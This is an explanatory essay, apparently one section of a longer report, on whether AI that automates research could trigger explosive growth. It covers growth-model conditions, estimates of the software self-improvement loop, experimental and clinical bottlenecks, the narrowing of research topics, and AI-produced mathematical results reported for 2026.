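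Trammell and Korinek, unlike Restrepo, let the stock of machines depend on output, but they still conclude that automating research alone may not be enough for explosive growth. In their basic case, people still produce the goods and β is the same for all research. Growth is then explosive only if λ ÷ β is above 1, and Bloom estimates this ratio at about one third. At that value, growth would slow under a constant population even if research were fully automated. If the population grew by 1% a year, automation would raise long-run technology growth from about 0.33% to 0.5%.

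This result differs from Davidson's mainly because of how the models treat chips and software. Trammell and Korinek's basic case contains only the last term of Davidson's condition, because no separate improvement in chips or software enlarges the AI workforce. If chips and software have their own, lower values of β, automated research can lead to explosive growth even though β is high elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek agree that this is possible. The models therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast chips and software can keep improving.

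Even in the basic case, there could be a large boom before growth fades. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending on information processing equipment is still below 2% of US GDP, so research compute could grow much faster than the economy for some time. The boom might also last long enough for virtual researchers to learn to automate production, which would remove the constraint that makes growth fade.

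AI research may also have better returns than human research. Human researchers communicate slowly, but extra compute can go into one larger, well-connected system, which might raise λ. Using copies of the best model would also prevent average ability from dropping as the workforce grows. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that λ ÷ β is about three fifths without that drop. By the one-sector condition above, fully automated research would then make growth explosive if machines did just over 40% of production tasks, compared with 68% on Bloom's estimate.

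Useful discoveries, however, may need information that only ordinary economic activity generates, such as records of how people do their jobs or how products fail. Progress would then depend on output growth even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers. Business stealing could also limit progress. In some growth models, new inventions replace old ones so quickly that further investment is no longer profitable, even when machines do all the research. Governments or a single large company could still fund research, so this is a weaker barrier than a shortage of good ideas.

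### Is the software loop strong enough today?

Software could drive the fastest feedback because AI researchers can improve it on the chips they already have. It is on the border of Davidson's condition, so small errors in βS can change whether the condition is met. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, which found that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved every year. They infer that βS is below 1 because the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency. But staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If efficiency there only doubles each year, βS is between 1 and about 1.6.

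Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test whether AI contributes enough to its own development to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress then speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the compute for training new models. This acceleration can begin before AI research is fully automated, but full automation does not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI improves.

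They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their rough calculation has three steps. First, algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, has tripled each year, and research effort has grown about as fast. Doubling research effort therefore roughly doubles efficiency, which corresponds to βS = 1. Second, doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. Third, for the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

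Cunningham and colleagues use the productivity gains that AI engineers report to estimate that each point has added about 9% to productivity since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5 times, so the loop speeds up progress but doesn't sustain itself. They also find signs that the gain per point is rising. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, because engineers may misjudge how much time AI saves them, and time saved on code may not speed up research.

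The answer depends just as much on the speed of algorithmic progress, where estimates differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several:

- A threefold yearly gain for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model (Ho and colleagues, 2024).
- A 3.5-fold yearly gain for the whole process of building a model (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025).
- A tenfold yearly gain, also for the whole process (Ho, 2026).
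- For pretraining, a 1.5-fold yearly gain in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025).

If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research inputs tripled, the threshold in the same calculation would fall from 15% to about 7% per point, and the current 9% would already exceed it. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold, the threshold would be about 18%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the threefold a year used in the calculation. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is more than tripling each year, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold is higher.

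Gundlach's estimates raise a further problem for an acceleration based on software alone, which would have to continue without more chips. If new methods save more compute in large models than in small ones, some of the measured progress in software came from the growth of training runs, and that progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

A loop that passes the threshold can also weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, further work can at most double its efficiency. AI might improve such code quickly and then have little left to gain, which would produce a growth spurt instead of lasting acceleration. Other methods have improved by factors of hundreds or more, so not every part of AI research is close to a ceiling.

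AI research could also accelerate without much effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI might become superb at tasks with quick, automatic checks, including many in software and mathematics, but improve slowly at work that needs real-world data. Aghion and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive from physical tasks. If physical tasks are essential to production, even a very rapid increase in machine intelligence may raise output only modestly, unless AI can also greatly speed up innovation in physical tasks.

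The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues combines all of AI's contributions in a single number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two of them: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. With fixed compute and a fixed human workforce, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

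Tadepalli's equations show why a larger AI workforce cannot replace a wider range of automated tasks, or the reverse. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. If the available compute can do as much work as 100 times the human research staff, but AI can perform only half of the tasks, research rises to about 5.5 times what people produce alone, because the tasks left to people hold it back. If AI can perform 90% of the tasks but the compute just matches the human staff, research only doubles, because the AI workforce is too small to cover so many tasks. With compute equal to 100 times the human staff and AI able to perform 90% of the tasks, research rises to about 68 times the human level.

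Efficiency and capability each have a rate of return, which has to be above 1 for growth to speed up. For efficiency, a return of 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort also doubles the effective AI workforce. Tadepalli's best estimate is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he starts from METR's finding that the length of software and research tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. From this he estimates a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate extrapolates from tasks with measured completion times to longer ones, so it could be too high if research contains many very long tasks that are unusually hard for AI.

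In simulations that draw each uncertain input from its plausible range, a software-driven explosion occurs 49% of the time. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mainly reflects uncertainty about efficiency, and better data from AI companies could raise or lower it substantially.

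Tadepalli's figure also covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. Running experiments and training new models take compute too, and a shortage for either could stop an acceleration that his two conditions would otherwise allow.

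## Would experiments and other slow steps hold AI research back?

An AI that does research still has to test its ideas for better training methods, and the tests use chips that could have run more AI researchers. The essay *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes from this trade-off that, as long as compute for test runs is the bottleneck, an AI whose ideas are no better than the best human researcher's isn't worth running.

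METR has so far observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns inside Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic has only doubled its pace, so it may not have reached the limits that a hundredfold speedup would meet. One Anthropic researcher already says that writing code is no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still are, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026).

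Work that happens outside a computer also slows other sciences. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them almost seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, and physical experiments and checking results then became the bottleneck. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

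Some research delays come from institutions, and others from nature. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that winning a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months. A funder could decide faster, but cells would still take as long to grow. It is unclear how much such natural delays would matter for technology once AI research no longer needs humans.

### Jones's model

The economist Benjamin Jones has built a model of how much faster research goes when machines improve at part of it. In Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the answer depends on three quantities:

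- the share of research tasks that machines perform
- how productive the machines are at those tasks
- the strength of bottlenecks, θ (theta), which describes how the results of separate tasks combine into progress.

At θ = 1, progress is an ordinary average of the tasks, so doing very well at one makes up for doing badly at another. At θ = −1, tasks are weak links to the same degree as writing and checking code in the earlier software example. As θ falls further, progress depends more and more on the slowest task alone. A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget, which it divides among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. It assigns each task to either machines or people, depending on which does more per dollar.

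Jones assumes that one third of research spending goes to machines and other non-labour inputs, because official statistics put labour's share at about two thirds. Suppose θ = −1 and machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already perform. As an illustration, a project that used to take 12 months, four for machine tasks and eight for human tasks, now takes eight, which is 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the third of its budget that went to machines on hiring 50% more people. If the larger staff finishes the human tasks 1.5 times as fast, the project takes 5.3 months, and research runs 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast as before.

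Most of that gain comes from the first increases in machine productivity. By the same formula, doubling productivity speeds up research by 23%, a tenfold increase by 68% and a hundredfold increase by 104%. Unlimited intelligence can speed it up by at most 125%.

Jones borrows the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to mean the extra progress that comes from slightly more capable machines. In the model, a 1% rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending, so a share of one third gives a gain of 0.33%. The gain can never exceed 1%, and it shrinks as machines improve because the laboratory then spends a smaller share of its budget on them.

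Much of the non-labour spending on research goes on microscopes, buildings and materials, which AI cannot replace. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, unlimited intelligence speeds up progress by just 44%. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth by that much, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, would still multiply living standards by about 50 over 150 years, rather than by about 15.

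Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. With θ = −1 and unlimited intelligence, the greatest possible speedup is

1 ÷ (h × (1 − m))²,

where h is the share of present human tasks that people still perform and m is the machines' initial share of spending. With m at one third, the formula gives these limits:

| Share of present human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speedup |
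|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

Going from 90% to 99% therefore matters more than any improvement in how well AI performs the first 90%. The table shows the initial speedup, part of which later fades if research gets harder as technology advances.

At the handoff, h is zero and the formula no longer sets a limit, but only because it assumes that every machine is infinitely productive. AI can make thinking almost free, but a particle accelerator would still cost money. Suppose fully automated research spends 90% of its budget on thinking and 10% on instruments, materials and test runs. Under Jones's assumptions, unlimited intelligence would then speed up progress at most 100-fold. If the budget were split equally, the limit would be fourfold.

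These limits are sensitive to θ. If bottlenecks are weaker, at θ = −0.5, the first row of the table rises from 2.25 to about 3.4 and the 90% row from 225 to 3,375. Jones's main evidence for −1 is his 2019 study with Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they measured how people's contributions combine, so applying the result to machines is an assumption.

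Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not progressed nearly that fast. Similarly, AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the structure of proteins, has not by itself sped up drug design very much. Both examples show that a huge improvement in one task has a limited effect, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if AI improved nearly every task at once.

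### Estimates for different fields

Jones, Johannes Hermle, Lukas Althoff and colleagues have since estimated the possible gains field by field in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). News coverage has reduced their results to a range, from doubled output in some fields to a 15-fold gain in computer science.

The estimates start from SciNet, a database of 7,262 research tasks that Althoff helped to build with language models. The researchers used a language model to compare how well suited AI is to different tasks, then converted the resulting scores into five levels, at which AI takes over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human hours. If every scientist used current AI, it would take over 27% to 52% of research hours, depending on the field.

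The next step, according to 新智元, is to compare costs. An hour of a researcher's time costs $95, and an hour of an AI agent's time costs $30. The agent needs 0.2 hours to save one human hour, so $6 of its time replaces $95 of a researcher's. An economic model with bottlenecks then converts the savings into research output, holding the total budget constant.

| Field | Current AI, used by everyone | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
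|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 times | about 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | about 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

The limit of about 16 is simply $95 divided by $6. It reflects an assumed price, not a discovery about computer science, and it would double if AI cost half as much. Chemistry has a different limit because about 40% of its research hours involve physical work. Jones's formula with θ = −1 gives a similar figure for such a field:

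1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × √(6 ÷ 95))² ≈ 3.3.

Halving the price of AI would raise this to only 3.9, and free AI would raise it to 6.25. A robot that can do laboratory work would therefore help chemistry more than a cheaper or more capable chatbot.

*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, stresses that these are scenarios built on assumptions, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the model also leaves out part of the cost of equipment and materials. This omission could matter most in computer science, where the estimated gain is largest. Much of the field needs no laboratory, but AI research needs large amounts of compute for test runs, so a 16-fold gain on a constant budget may be out of reach there.

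### Intelligence saturation

The same argument can apply to the output of the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching demand a lot of thought but count as physical because somebody has to be in the room. Intelligence makes physical work more effective but cannot replace it. If the physical sector stays the same size, each further increase in intelligence adds less to output, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation.

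If the inputs in the earlier software example are intelligence and physical work instead of writing and checking code, and the numbers stay the same, doubling intelligence raises total output by 33%. Once intelligence has grown 64-fold, doubling it again adds less than 1%. This result depends on an elasticity of substitution below 1. Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity from an estimate of how easily manufacturers replace workers with machines, which may not describe how AI and physical production combine.

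They also cite evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that cognitive ability is slightly lower among the very highest earners than among those just below them. But differences between people are tiny compared with the difference between one researcher and millions of fast copies. The fall in the cost of computing is a better comparison because it was enormous, and even so it contributed only moderately to economic growth.

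A larger limitation is that the model treats intelligence as an input to production, not as a source of new technology. More intelligence may add little to output when physical labour is scarce, but research could also produce machines that do the physical work. Kording and Marinescu recognise that technology might turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would weaken saturation. Their argument is therefore strongest for the few years in which AI improves much faster than anyone can build factories and robots, and weaker for the long run, when research can change what the physical sector can do.

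### Are more workers what technology lacks?

Some forecasters expect AI to overcome physical obstacles quickly. Cotra has written that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) separates two claims in this argument. The first is that AIs will improve very rapidly once they automate AI research, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. The second is that a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle to building such technologies. Almost nobody has tested the second claim by working out how hard any particular technology is to build.

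Epoch AI proposes that researchers pick one technology, specify how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimate how long development would take. Similar exercises have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to argue that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that had succeeded. And a calculation like Tsiolkovsky's can show that a design is possible, but not how many prototypes will fail first.

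Damon Binder's study of energy is the only public example Epoch AI knows of that makes explicit assumptions about advanced AI. Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and finds that it could double in size within weeks. If that is right, physical production need not be slow. But the study assumes that the robots already exist, and it concerns building more of a known design. Developing a new design requires tests, some of which must wait for the results of earlier ones.

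### What can run in parallel?

Adding AI researchers can make up for slow experiments if the experiments don't depend on one another's results. Ten laboratories can answer ten independent questions in the time one laboratory needs for one, but they are hardly faster than one when each question depends on the answer to the last.

Suppose engineers are trying to improve a battery, and the variants they test vary in quality along a bell curve centred on the current design. On average, the best of ten variants will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the current design, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Having ten times as many laboratories lets the engineers test ten times as many variants at once, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. If they instead run 100 tests as ten rounds of ten, starting each round from the previous winner, they gain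 about 15 standard deviations but take ten times as long as they would running all 100 at once.

If each round of testing takes three years and doubles performance, the technology improves by about 26% a year. More laboratories can increase the gain in each round, but with diminishing returns. If a test takes an hour, more than 8,000 rounds can fit in a year. This is one reason to expect software to improve faster than medicine, although training a large AI model can take months.

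Robots that build laboratories mainly increase the number of tests that can run at once. They would also take over the physical tasks that limit chemistry to a three- or fourfold gain in Anthropic's scenarios. That could remove much of the limit where tests are laborious but quick, such as mixing and measuring thousands of compounds, but it would help much less where the experiment itself is slow.

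Better experiment design can reduce the number of rounds. If one of 1,000 possible explanations is correct, finding it takes about ten rounds when each experiment rules out half of those that remain, but only three when each rules out 90%. Skilled AI researchers might make many sciences several times faster this way, but each remaining round would take as long as before.

Simulation can replace some rounds of experiment when scientists already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power. *A proposed public registry*, from the University of Michigan institute MICDE, distinguishes advances that a strong enough intelligence could make using existing data from those that need new observations and so have to "wait on physical events". MICDE proposes a registry because nobody yet knows which advances belong in which group. If many important ones need only existing data, AI could make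 a large burst of discoveries before slow experiments limit the pace.

### A drug in its final trial

Drug development combines most of these delays. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, using AI. In September 2026 the company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

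Human trials begin after AI has helped find the drug. If discovery takes four years and trials take six, an AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, a speedup of about 1.7 times. In Jones's example, the laboratory could use the money it saved to speed up the remaining work, but in a drug trial money cannot shorten how long doctors must monitor a patient's lungs.

The possible remedies speed up only some parts of a trial. More hospitals can recruit patients faster, and AI can prepare documents and analyse results within hours. But if doctors need to know whether a drug is safe after a year of use, treating 12,000 patients for a month cannot replace treating 1,000 for a year. A reliable early sign of benefit, such as a substance in the blood, could shorten the wait, but it would first take long trials to show that the sign predicts how patients do later. An accurate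 enough simulation of the body might eventually replace some tests, though building it would also require data from real patients. In this sense medicine may never completely pass the handoff, because its research would still need human patients even without human scientists.

Choosing better drugs to test could still greatly increase the number that reach patients. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials now succeeds, and AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments. Companies could also test many drugs at once if enough patients volunteered. Each drug would take as long to test as before, but after the first few years, new ones would arrive much more often.

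Progress is slower when one drug's trial results have to guide the design of the next drug. If a trial shows that blocking a certain protein helps only some patients, researchers may need another trial to find out why. If each trial takes four years, only five can be run one after another in 20 years, however many AI researchers study the results.

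## Would AI researchers keep finding new directions?

Growth models include how much research an economy does but mostly leave out which problems it addresses. This matters if AI researchers, once they no longer need humans, work quickly through existing lines of research but rarely open new ones. Technology would then stagnate for lack of variety, however much compute went into research.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises the inventor Ray Kurzweil's account of technological progress. Each technology improves quickly and then levels off, tracing an S-curve, and another technology then takes over. Kurzweil calls this a "cascade of S-curves". He treats the succession as a law, but so far people have started the new curves, and AI might not start more if it takes over the research.

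Suppose ten lines of research remain open, and each can raise productivity by 30% before it levels off. Together they would raise productivity nearly 14-fold, which would take about 130 years at 2% growth a year and about 14 years at 20%. Faster research would reach the same level sooner, and growth would then stop unless researchers had opened an eleventh line. This is a separate problem from diminishing returns, which extra effort can offset, because more work on a finished line adds nothing.

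### Why variety might run short

Economists regard most human innovation as the recombination of existing ideas, so AI systems might keep finding new directions even if they can only recombine the human work they learn from. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, give the example of Thomas Edison, who got the idea of a domestic electric lighting network by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. When the Hubble Space Telescope's first images came back blurred, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening.

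Combinations of ideas are also hard to exhaust. A thousand ideas make about 500,000 pairs, and each useful pair becomes a new idea to combine with the rest. Recombination is more likely to fail because AI cannot tell which pairs are promising, or because the next step depends on something nobody has yet observed, than because the pairs run out.

Many copies of a few models might also produce similar ideas. In the earlier battery example, the best of 1,000 independent variants was about 3.2 standard deviations better than the current design. If copies of one model proposed all 1,000, and three quarters of the variance in quality came from assumptions the copies share, the best would be only about 1.6 standard deviations better on average, which is what a dozen independent researchers would achieve. In the ideas production function, this duplication lowers λ. Developers could reduce the duplication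 by training different models or giving the copies different starting points, but it is uncertain how much variety that would restore.

Research might also drift towards problems with plentiful data, where AI works best. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there.

### Do AI tools narrow science?

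The largest study of this drift covers scientists who use AI, not AI that works alone. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a test sample. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

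Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues mapped papers in a mathematical space so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured how wide a region different batches of papers covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered a region 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers, and they were narrower in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

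Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of crowding around popular results, since researchers in an emerging field usually respond to one another's work. However, the papers that followed up a given AI paper covered slightly more ground than usual, so the narrowing comes from the AI papers themselves clustering on the same topics. The main cause appears to be data availability. Funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference.

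The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed, because AI papers make up less than 1% of the sample. AI users also publish so much more that their combined work may cover more topics. Hao and colleagues cannot fully establish that AI use causes the narrowing, because scientists in data-rich fields may have more reason to adopt AI.

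The study is even weaker evidence about what would happen once AI research no longer needs humans. Most of the AI methods in it are older tools that find patterns in data, and the results for recent language models are preliminary. People chose the topics, often with their careers in mind. An autonomous AI researcher might instead collect data where little exists, but if its owners rewarded quick, measurable results, it would have the same reason to keep to topics that already have plenty of data.

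AI can also produce the missing data and so draw scientists towards neglected subjects. A 2026 study by Hill and Stein, which Bazzichi and colleagues cite, found that after AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of many proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures.

### Competition can favour safer ideas

Even a very creative AI might not lead to adventurous research, because firms decide which ideas to pursue. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms innovate by combining two existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas are. Distant combinations succeed less often, but each success adds more to knowledge and earns larger profits, which last only until the next innovator takes the market.

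AI makes every combination easier and helps most with distant ones, for instance by giving a chemist access to an unfamiliar field. But it also speeds up business stealing, because cheaper research brings in more rivals. Distant combinations are riskier because they give rivals more opportunities to build on. If they opened no more opportunities than nearby ones, automation would never shift research away from distant combinations in this model.

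Expected growth in knowledge is

growth = H × ln Q,

where H is the average number of innovations a year and Q is the factor by which each one raises the stock of knowledge. If one innovation a year raises knowledge by 10%, growth is about 9.5%. Suppose AI doubles the number of innovations, but firms respond to the extra competition with less ambitious projects. Growth rises to 11.7% if each innovation now adds 6%, and falls to 7.8% if each adds only 4%. Automation therefore speeds up progress as long as the gain in frequency outweighs the loss in size.

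Bazzichi and colleagues simulate both outcomes. In their main simulation, firms combine increasingly distant ideas until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then shift back toward closer ones. Growth rises throughout because innovations keep arriving more often. In an alternative simulation, distant ideas bring larger gains than in the main one but open more opportunities for rivals, and new firms speed up discovery more. Firms start shifting back toward closer ideas when AI performs about 25% of tasks. Growth peaks when AI performs about 70% of tasks, and further automation slows it.

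Bazzichi and colleagues prove that, with the number of firms and the level of automation held fixed, firms choose ideas too close together for society's good whenever one innovation raises knowledge by less than about 172%, a condition that practically any real innovation meets. The simulations use illustrative values, not estimates, and people still do some of the research at every level of automation. But firms that owned fully automated laboratories would face similar competition, so the problem could persist after AI takes over research. Governments could reduce it with longer-lasting patents or public funding for ambitious projects.

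However, research further from existing knowledge is not always better. In models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, AI fills gaps between existing results. Moderately capable AI keeps scientists close to what they already know, and only highly capable AI makes them more exploratory. That exploration can slow growth by spreading knowledge more thinly.

### What AI did in mathematics

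The mathematical results of 2026 are a more direct test of whether AI can produce original ideas. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions and partial solutions to 372 open problems, all from an unreleased internal model. Two of the results concern how many steps a computer needs to multiply two n-digit numbers and to calculate a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The multiplication method children learn takes about n² steps. Faster methods take about n × log n, or about 20 million steps instead of a trillion for million-digit numbers.

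Researchers widely believed that n × log n steps was the best possible. According to *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), OpenAI's model broke this barrier, which had stood since the 1960s, with methods that take about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps. For million-digit numbers, that formula implies a saving of less than one step. The result matters because it showed that the supposed limit was wrong.

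In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains the AI's multiplication method. The standard approach applies a Fourier transform to the digits of each number, multiplies the results point by point and reverses the transform. The AI's method arranges the digits in a grid with many dimensions, which divides one large transform into many small ones. It carries these out with two known algorithms, Rader's and Bluestein's, and lines up their elementary steps so that groups of them form another standard operation, the Walsh transform. It saves a little work by processing a very large number of Walsh transforms together.

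This was largely recombination, since people had supplied most of the ingredients, yet it overturned a decades-old belief. An AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a problem in combinatorics, likewise drew on class field theory, a branch of number theory. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* credits the counterexample with adding class field theory to the tools combinatorialists use.

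OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks less like recombination. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is hard to compute even slightly better approximations than standard methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". This was her first reaction to a paper she found almost unreadable, but she knows the existing codes well.

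AI has also contradicted expert opinion, which is evidence that it does not merely repeat the views in its training data. In July, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had thought true. Since the late 1960s, researchers had tried to find the lowest exponent ω for which a computer can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^ω steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was 2. In November, OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

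That proof means neither humans nor AI can lower the exponent any further, so this line of research has ended in a plateau rather than stagnation.

None of this has yet improved technology much in the economic sense. Buterin notes that most of the new algorithms are faster only for inputs far larger than anyone would use. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas behind them.

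### Who chose the problems?

People posed the best-known problems, some of them long ago. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who disproved it with Claude. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for its October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and published results on about 9% of them.

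People seem to have contributed little after OpenAI set the problems. The company said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), so outsiders cannot check whether the other prompts contained useful hints.

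Alpöge contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he and Claude completed in November. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he steered the work towards combining two very different ideas from a simpler setting, then identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there and supplied dozens of surprising steps. In this case a person chose the direction and AI did much of the work of pursuing it.

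The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account suggests that the proof uses a new connection. It is 17 million lines of computer code, which independent mathematicians have verified with several proof-checking programs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

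There are early signs that AI results can open research directions as well as close them. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with an OpenAI result from 6 October and ends on 16 November, so that result helped lead to a much larger one within six weeks. Another October result, which rules out zeros in a region where nobody had been able to do so, has already led to follow-up work. In August, Anthropic reported a new result about the zeros that Claude had found by accident while attempting the Riemann hypothesis. This is a small example of AI changing its target, though within a problem that people had set.

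Leading AI systems seem to converge on the same targets. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which calculations are inherently hard. But the two proofs establish different bounds (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*), so neither simply duplicates the other. People also work on the same famous problems. When Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alessandro Maria Masullo had already drafted a separate 900-page attempt without AI.

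### Fields where checking is expensive

In mathematics, failed ideas cost little. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results used $100 to $1,000 of compute. Even if each of the 4,000 attempts had cost $1,000, OpenAI would have spent about $11,000 per published result.

Cheap tests help most with unusual ideas, because most of those ideas fail. If one in 1,000 succeeds, finding it takes about $1 million if each test costs $1,000, but $1 billion if each test costs $1 million. The same AI could therefore try many unusual ideas in mathematics but few in medicine, where tests can also take years. A field with expensive tests needs researchers who can judge which ideas are promising before testing them. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of that ability, because an AI can succeed there by testing many ideas.

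The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams says this ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI research is an intermediate case. It has clear tests, but large training runs are expensive, and AI working alone fell far short of human researchers in Owen and Bye's experiment. Much of software and algorithm design can be tested more quickly, so a lack of variety is less likely to stop the software feedback loop than to hold back medicine or materials science.

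Benchmarks can make AI's originality look more general than it is. Epoch AI, for example, includes an open problem in its collection only if a computer can verify the solution. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Mathematicians judge that over years, as they find out which results lead to others. Similarly, it can take years to learn whether anyone finds a new technology useful.

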